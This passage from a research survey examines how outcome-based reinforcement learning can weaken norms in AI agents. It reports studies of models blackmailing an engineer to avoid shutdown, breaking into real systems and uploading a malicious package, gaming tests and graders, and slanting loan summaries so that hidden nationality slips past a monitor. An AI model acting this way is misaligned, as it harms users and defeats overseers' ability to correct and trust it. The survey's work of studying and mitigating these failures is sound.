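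*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) offers a theoretical account of such cases. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 1 point, breaking the rule raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and the monitor catches one violation in five. Breaking the rule then increases the agent's expected reward unless the penalty exceeds 1.5 points. If the agent learns to halve its chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 3 points to remove that advantage. Baum argues that training can therefore favour treating safety rules as obstacles, and that extra safety training may not help if the agent can tell it apart from ordinary tasks.

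Baum's account depends on violations increasing the reward, as they did in the experiments with loopholes, so it doesn't apply to norms that have no effect on the reward.

### Refusals after training on search

Most questions used to train a search agent are harmless, so refusing harmful ones neither gains nor loses reward. Training could still weaken refusals because searching and refusing use the same parameters. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* tested for this effect in Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

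In ordinary use, the trained models kept much of their earlier caution and tended to turn harmful requests into safe search queries. But when the researchers forced the reply to begin with a search, before the model could refuse, the trained models wrote many more harmful queries than the original models did. One harmful search also tended to lead to others. By the researchers' measure, the safety of the queries fell by up to 68.6%.

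The same researchers then identified directions in the models' internal activity that control how safe the queries are, and found that reinforcement learning gradually moved the models towards the harmful end. This experiment comes closer than the others described here to testing the argument, because it measured a representation, its causal role and a change during training.

However, the model's position along the direction changed, while the argument is about the encoding's influence over action. The researchers added a penalty for moving towards the harmful end, which restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy, even though all the training questions were harmless. This suggests that the encoding still had influence, because the penalty should not have helped if the direction no longer affected the queries.

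The forced opening is artificial, though someone who controls the start of a model's reply could do the same. Its effect also suggests that the model's caution depended partly on having a chance to refuse before it acted. An agent that searches by habit may do so without first considering whether to refuse, even if it would still recognise the request as harmful.

Access to a search tool can itself make a model less safe. *SafeSearch* (2025), which measured only behaviour, found that search agents are more likely to produce harmful outputs than the language models they are built on. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to track someone's location without consent, while a search agent might fetch court cases and summarise the methods they describe. Fine-tuning the agents to be more useful made the problem worse.

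Supervised fine-tuning on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks can also weaken refusals. A drop in safety after agent training is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards in particular caused it. The tools, the change in the kind of text the model sees, and the habit of acting immediately could all contribute.

### Teaching conduct beforehand

Some bad behaviour may come from pre-training and survive later training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* discusses tests in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged this or whether later training had failed to remove a tendency from pre-training. It now thinks the second explanation is largely right, because almost all its safety training at the time used ordinary conversations without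 tools.

If so, the main problem was that good conduct in conversation did not carry over to work as an agent, and this weakness was present before outcome training affected the norm. Anthropic based this judgement partly on a scaled-down version of its training with a smaller model, so it is not conclusive.

Anthropic then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the texts were unrelated to the test. In another experiment, training on examples in which the model resisted temptation reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to include the model's reasons, the rate fell to 3%.

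To test whether such gains last, Anthropic prepared several versions of a small model and gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better than the others throughout training, both in avoiding bad conduct and in actively doing good. This experiment, too, measured only behaviour.

As with the mazes, however, the later reward in this experiment didn't conflict with the earlier values. The reinforcement learning environments were designed to make the model harmless, so the reward supported the conduct the documents described. A harder test would use the same starting versions and reward them only for finishing tasks in which bad conduct helps.

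The experiments at the UK institute show that the content of earlier documents can also last through later training. The Olmo models went through instruction training after they were trained on documents about the loopholes, and they still used that information when cheating was rewarded. This shows that knowledge survived, which the argument already assumes, but not that a value did.

### Recklessness in security exercises

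Anthropic's September 2026 assessment also covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

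Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out how much this belief affected its behaviour, Anthropic edited the evidence the model could see and restarted it from points in the run. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

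These tests change the facts on which a norm depends, much like telling a coding agent that anyone may delete a certain folder. Opus 4.7's response suggests that a norm about authorisation had some influence, but not enough to make it check whether it had permission in the first place. Mythos 5 gave much less weight to possible harm. The forum post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes this as a gap between "consequence knowledge" (being able to explain what would happen) and "consequence salience" (letting that information limit what one does).

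The tests measured how the models behaved when the evidence was altered, but did not measure whether an internal norm caused that behaviour. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be.

Anthropic then searched its training records for a cause, using an automatic classifier to find episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified ignoring it and broke it. In 42% of the cases found for Mythos 5, the model's justification was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. For example, it noted that restarting a program was technically a violation but that only the final file would be graded.

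An outcome reward leaves this gap open. If the reward steadily reinforced such excuses, they should have become more common during training. The table shows the share of all training episodes that the classifier flagged.

| Model | Early in training | Late in training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | −0.3 |
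| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |

The rates stayed level or fell, which is evidence against a strong general pressure towards this kind of reasoning. But the classifier could detect only excuses that a model wrote down. Training also differed between models in several ways, so other rewards may have offset any such pressure. The excuses in training were milder than the reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic says the connection between them is unclear.

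Anthropic designed some of its environments to create the opposite pressure. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left a few early versions of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Mythos 5's training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, so asking a question could lower the model's reward.

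Anthropic later compared Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midpoint on more of these alignment environments. It scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, and the average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment environments. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The comparison shows that the choice of environments can greatly change a model's conduct, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving the reward only at the end.

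The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape their test environments. That would fit the results from the altered Opus 4.8. If so, flawed tasks that reward misconduct matter more than the number of steps before the reward.

### Reasoning about the reward

Some models now reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. OpenAI found elaborate reasoning like this in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, though it often had difficulty telling whether the model thought it was in training or in a test. OpenAI calls it "reward-seeking" when a model goes further and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In the earlier example, a reward-seeking agent would ask before deleting a file only if it expected asking to be rewarded.

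A model could also reason about how rewards will change it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes examples of this in transcripts that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research collected while testing the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

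Reasoning of this kind could protect a norm from outcome training. An agent that valued asking permission might keep asking, even though it earned less reward, so that training didn't weaken the habit. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

The evidence is what the model wrote, so it concerns the motives the model stated. It comes from tests of a finished model, and nobody has shown that the model's reasoning preserved any goal during training. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably developed from reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning, but that is their best guess from reading many transcripts, and it doesn't establish that sparse rewards were the cause.

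### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changes only how sparse the reward is and then measures whether a norm still affects what the model does. Such an experiment would need several copies of one language model with a known encoding of a norm, such as asking before deleting files. All the copies would train on the same tasks, and asking would reduce the chance of success by the same amount for each. Some copies would get the whole reward at the end, while others would get the same total in parts as they made progress.

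The researchers would disable the encoding before and after training and measure how much less often each copy asked. They would also need a third set of copies for which asking had no effect on success. If the norm lost influence equally under both kinds of reward but kept it in the third set, the loss would have occurred because asking reduced success, not because rewards were sparse. If the norm lost influence more slowly when the reward came only at the end, this would support the earlier calculation that noise protects norms that reduce success. If the norm lost influence in the third set, this would suggest some other effect of training.

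Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. The search study found directions that control the safety of queries and tracked them through training, and Golechha and colleagues compared training on the same reward when breaking a rule could increase it and when it could not. Researchers would also need to repeat each kind of training many times. The two runs of Olmo 7B differed only in their random seed, yet one model framed a colleague in 65% of tests and the other in 39%.

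## Whether rewarding steps would make norms guide action

A process reward can score a step's progress, meaning how much it raises the chance of success, or its conduct, meaning whether it was right or permitted regardless of its effect on the result. Methods that divide a final reward among steps score progress, and so do PRMs that predict value. Improving either would make an agent more skilful, but would not give it a reason to follow a norm that doesn't help with the task.

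### A perfect progress score

For the coding agent, a perfect progress score would equal each step's true advantage. As the earlier arithmetic showed, asking before deleting a file would then score zero if it had no effect on the pass rate, and below zero if it lowered the pass rate. But the agent should ask because the file belongs to the user, and the tests don't measure that. Solving credit assignment would therefore not solve the problem of norms.

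A conduct score could change this. Suppose a judge adds a reward $c$ whenever the agent asks before deleting something. In the small model used earlier, the average update to the norm's influence $w$ becomes

$$\Delta w \propto \pi(1-\pi)\,(D+c)\,n$$

where $D$ is the effect of asking on the pass rate, $\pi$ is the probability of asking and $n$ is how active the norm's encoding is. With $D = -0.05$, training strengthens the norm if $c$ is greater than 0.05. The trainer can't use potential-based shaping for this, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and the purpose here is to change it.

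As with the test result, the same reward also strengthens a mere habit of asking and any expectation that asking leads to reward. It can therefore make an agent ask more often without determining why it asks.

### Norms in text games

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to train agents to follow norms. It took the norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. A classifier trained on the strip scored descriptions of actions as normative or not. Two of the agents multiplied the task reward by a number based on the classifier's output. A third kept the task reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions at each step.

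In one game, a superhero could stop a bank robbery peacefully or by a shorter, violent route. An agent trained on the task reward alone preferred the violent route, while the two agents with modified rewards almost always took the peaceful one. Following the norm did not reduce the task reward, since every agent learned to earn the maximum.

In another game, a post office clerk earned rewards for stamping forms and missed a chance to earn one whenever the clerk helped a customer or colleague. The agents with modified rewards hardly ever helped, because helping earned no task reward and multiplying zero by a high score for good conduct still gives zero. Only the agent that re-ranked its actions helped often, and it earned about 40% of the highest task score observed. This agent gave up the most task score to follow its norms, but its good conduct came from a filter on its choices, not from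 a changed reward.

The classifier was also unreliable. On average, it scored "annoy teammates" as more normative (0.345) than non-normative (0.218), and "go south" as more non-normative (0.365) than normative (0.279). The superhero agent's behaviour also depended on how the actions were worded. It strongly preferred normative actions with two sets of descriptions, but chose a mixture when a third set described the same actions.

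### Standards of evidence in medicine

Researchers can use language models to judge conduct in more detail. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical questions by searching for evidence, and rewarded steps that met the standards of evidence-based medicine. Clinicians helped write yes-or-no questions about whether the model forms a clear clinical question, finds relevant evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews its conclusion. Automatic refinement and a medical expert's edits cut the list from 26 questions to 15. A separate language model then judged each step on the questions that applied to it.

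The score for step $k$ of run $i$ is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05$$

The first term is the usual GRPO score for the whole run. The second uses GiGPO's grouping method to compare the step's conduct with that of other steps taken in similar situations. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
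|---|---|---|
| Search tools, no reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome reward and one conduct score per run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward and a conduct score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The average conduct score rose from 32.0% to 47.4% for the smaller model and from 35.1% to 50.7% for the larger one. With a single conduct score for the whole run, the averages reached only 40.0% and 42.2%, respectively. Under a single score, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model evaluates evidence several steps later. Precise credit assignment therefore helps a trainer reward conduct as well as progress.

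The models learned the standards fairly separately. When the researchers left out the questions about applying evidence to the patient, the smaller model's score on that standard fell by 8.5 points, while its scores on the other four changed by about a point or less. But leaving out the questions about finding evidence also lowered the score for appraising it by 5.9 points, so the standards are not fully independent. Still, the models seem to have learned a set of graded behaviours more than a general commitment to careful medicine. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the questions and still make unsupported claims.

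In medicine, good conduct also tends to produce right answers, so the two rewards rarely conflict. They are more likely to conflict for the coding agent, because asking before deleting may lower its pass rate. If half of the comparable steps ask before deleting, their standardised conduct scores are +1 and the others are −1, which at a weight of 0.05 creates a gap of 0.10 in favour of asking. If asking also lowers a pass rate of about 50% by five percentage points, this creates a gap of about 0.10 against asking, and the two would cancel. A norm that lowered the pass rate by ten points would still weaken.

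### When nobody rewards the norm any more

A developer might reward conduct in one stage of training, then reward only results in the next. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated such a change with an agent in a small grid. The agent lost 0.045 points for each forward move and received 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver when it reached a green square. After 6,000 attempts the caregiver left, and the agent's performance rapidly fell to zero.

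A second version of the agent learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and used those predictions as a reward after the caregiver had gone. It kept reaching the square with no measurable loss. It also continued to learn in grids with five obstacles after practising with only one. When the caregiver had rewarded the agent for helping another player whose path was blocked by a boulder, the agent continued helping after the caregiver had gone only if it used the predicted rewards.

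Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as a problem for any system that learns from reinforcement, but their result depends on the fact that moving reduced the agent's reward, which made standing still the best policy once the caregiver left. The experiment therefore resembles the case where asking lowers the agent's reward, not the case where asking makes no difference.

The internal substitute is a second reward model, and it preserved the behaviour by continuing to train the agent, so this doesn't show that the policy itself had come to be guided by the caregiver's values. A developer could similarly keep a learned judge of conduct active through every later stage of training, but the policy might then exploit the judge, as policies do with PRMs. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to travel in loops that earned more and more internal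 reward, and reached the green square less often.

### Means that become ends

Asking before deleting is mostly a means of respecting the user's wishes. A reward for asking could teach the agent to value asking for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this can be, using an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns no points. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and then to a goal state, where it gains $M$ points before returning to the common state.

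Let $M$ be 100, and suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. One full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by changing the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 2, which is 2% of the reward for the goal. The full cycle now earns 102 points in 102 steps, or 1 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 2 per step, so the agent stays there forever. By the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

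The problem arises when an agent can collect the small reward repeatedly but the large one only rarely. A coding agent passes its final check at most once per run. If every request to delete a file earned 0.1, the agent could create 20 scratch files, ask about deleting each one, and earn twice as much as it would for a successful repair. A limit on turns would cap the reward available this way. A penalty for deleting without asking would be harder to exploit, because extra questions earn nothing once the agent has avoided the penalty.

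People who rate an agent's steps can cause the same confusion. Someone may prefer a step because of where it leads, but the learning algorithm treats that preference as a reward for the step itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their model of human choices, a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons of single steps recovers each state's value instead of its reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They attribute this failure to the same confusion.

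The earlier theorem showed that progress rewards leave the best policy unchanged when they are accurate advantages. Conduct rewards can change the best policy, so their designers have to specify the right conduct.

### Good conduct for the sake of the score

Even a well-designed conduct score does not determine the agent's reasons for acting. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, which is a fitting response to the situation, whereas someone who donates to look good performs the same act without responding fittingly. Many researchers treat morality as another goal to express in a reward function. Knoks and Slavkovik call this approach sensible but very general, and point out that an agent trained on human feedback can offer little justification beyond having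 maximised the reward.

The agent's reason for asking matters when the judge can't detect a deletion, even if a developer cares only about good behaviour. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points each time it asks before deleting, the judge awards 0.10 points for asking, and the judge can detect 80 of every 100 deletions. The other 20 happen inside scripts. Over 100 deletions, an agent that always asks gains 8 − 5 = 3 points compared with one that never asks. An agent that asks only when the judge can detect the deletion gains 8 − 4 = 4 points. Training therefore favours asking selectively if the agent can tell which deletions the judge can detect.

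Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *MONA* with a language model at Google DeepMind. The model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

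Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. The monitor's penalties were close to zero, yet the decisions were better than any model could make without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, performance dropped sharply. In one run they reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still avoided mentioning it, probably because it was reluctant to do so before training began. It therefore kept to the wording of the norm even when rewarded for breaking it, but defeated the norm's purpose by still passing on the information.

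### Rewarding foresight instead of results

The loan model learned to slant its summaries because better decisions later on earned a reward that flowed back to the summary. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, cuts this connection. It trains each action only on what the agent receives for that action:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Although the agent optimises only for the short term, the approval takes later steps into account, so the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer sees the point of each step. It has no incentive to prepare a later trick that the overseer wouldn't endorse.

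For the coding agent, this removes $D$ from the update for asking. If asking at turn 30 makes a pass at turn 60 slightly less likely, the lost reward doesn't affect the update at turn 30. An overseer who thinks the agent should ask can reinforce asking without having to outweigh the reward lost on the final test. But an overseer who approves only of what helps the repair would again be scoring progress.

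MONA prevented the trick in the loan experiment. The model made about the best decisions possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced simple tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests that it never saw. A third experiment used a grid in which an agent could block a camera and be rewarded twice for one job. The agent did so when trained to look far ahead, but not when trained with MONA.

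The approval has to be based on a forecast of a step's results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on actual results instead, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the loan model went back to slanting its summaries. This is a reason not to use the restart methods described earlier to protect norms. Those methods measure what a step really leads to, including any reward it earns by deceiving the checker, so more accurate measurement reinforces successful deception more efficiently.

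An agent trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer fails to understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first thought was a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test outputs, and the agent can still try to mislead the overseer about the current step. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they don't show whether an overseer could give useful approval for all 60 turns of a repair. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect better monitoring to be enough for now.

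### Changing what the reward teaches

Another group of methods keeps the reward unchanged and tries to change the motive that training reinforces. The best tested is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data that showed a bad behaviour and added an instruction asking for that behaviour to every training prompt. When they removed the instruction after training, the model showed the behaviour much less often than a model trained without the instruction.

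In one case, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the expected output for one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It had apparently learned from the examples to write code and follow instructions, but not to cheat unprompted.

A likely explanation is that training has little to change when an instruction already makes the model cheat. Instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. Small changes in wording can weaken the method. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

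For the coding agent, the training prompt might state that the user has agreed to all deletions in this exercise. Deleting a file without asking would then not break any norm, and the agent could earn its reward without learning to disregard users. The developer would remove the statement from the prompt when people started using the agent.

Wichers and colleagues tested only imitation of fixed examples. The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts and almost never after the experimenters removed the instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation still cheated at average rates of 23% to 45% across four test conditions, while a model trained with no safeguard cheated 49.8% of the time in one condition. Inoculation may work better at stopping bad conduct from spreading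 to other tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time. Without inoculation, it also became more misaligned on unrelated tasks, much as in Anthropic's study of reward hacking. With inoculation, it scored about the same on those tasks as models that had never learned to cheat.

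Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, did give the model those opinions once it learned to cheat. It seems easier to add a new association than to undo an old one, and a model's agreement with a statement doesn't reliably predict how later training will affect the model.

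Inoculation may hide a bad trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 behaved badly under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type, then removed the token after training. In one test, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time with an existing version of the method and 0.1% with theirs. Their analysis suggests that the trait was still in the model, tied to an input that users couldn't enter. Gradient routing removes the trait by storing the effects of flagged examples in separate parameters and then deleting those parameters, but two of the three models they tested kept less of the wanted behaviour.

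*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach by labelling each training example with the kind of evaluation it received, in the hope that the model will behave well when a label describes stricter oversight. Its two experiments are small proofs of concept.

Anders makes a more radical proposal in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. If flawed rewards will teach a model some bad motive, the developer can try to choose which one. The chosen motive is like a spillway, which carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, the developer would teach the model to want a high score on the current task, by whatever criteria the developer announces. Training that rewards cheating should then strengthen this limited desire instead of a more dangerous one. Once the model is in use, the developer would promise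 it a perfect score whatever it does, so its other motives should guide its actions.

If a coding agent were guaranteed full marks, it would have nothing to gain by deleting a file without asking. Whether it asked would then depend on whether its respect for the user had survived training, which Anders regards as a key uncertainty. A desire for a high score is enough to produce every rewarded action, so it might displace better motives such as respect for the user. It could also lead the model to cheat earlier and more often during training. Anders and colleagues are running experiments but have not yet reported results.
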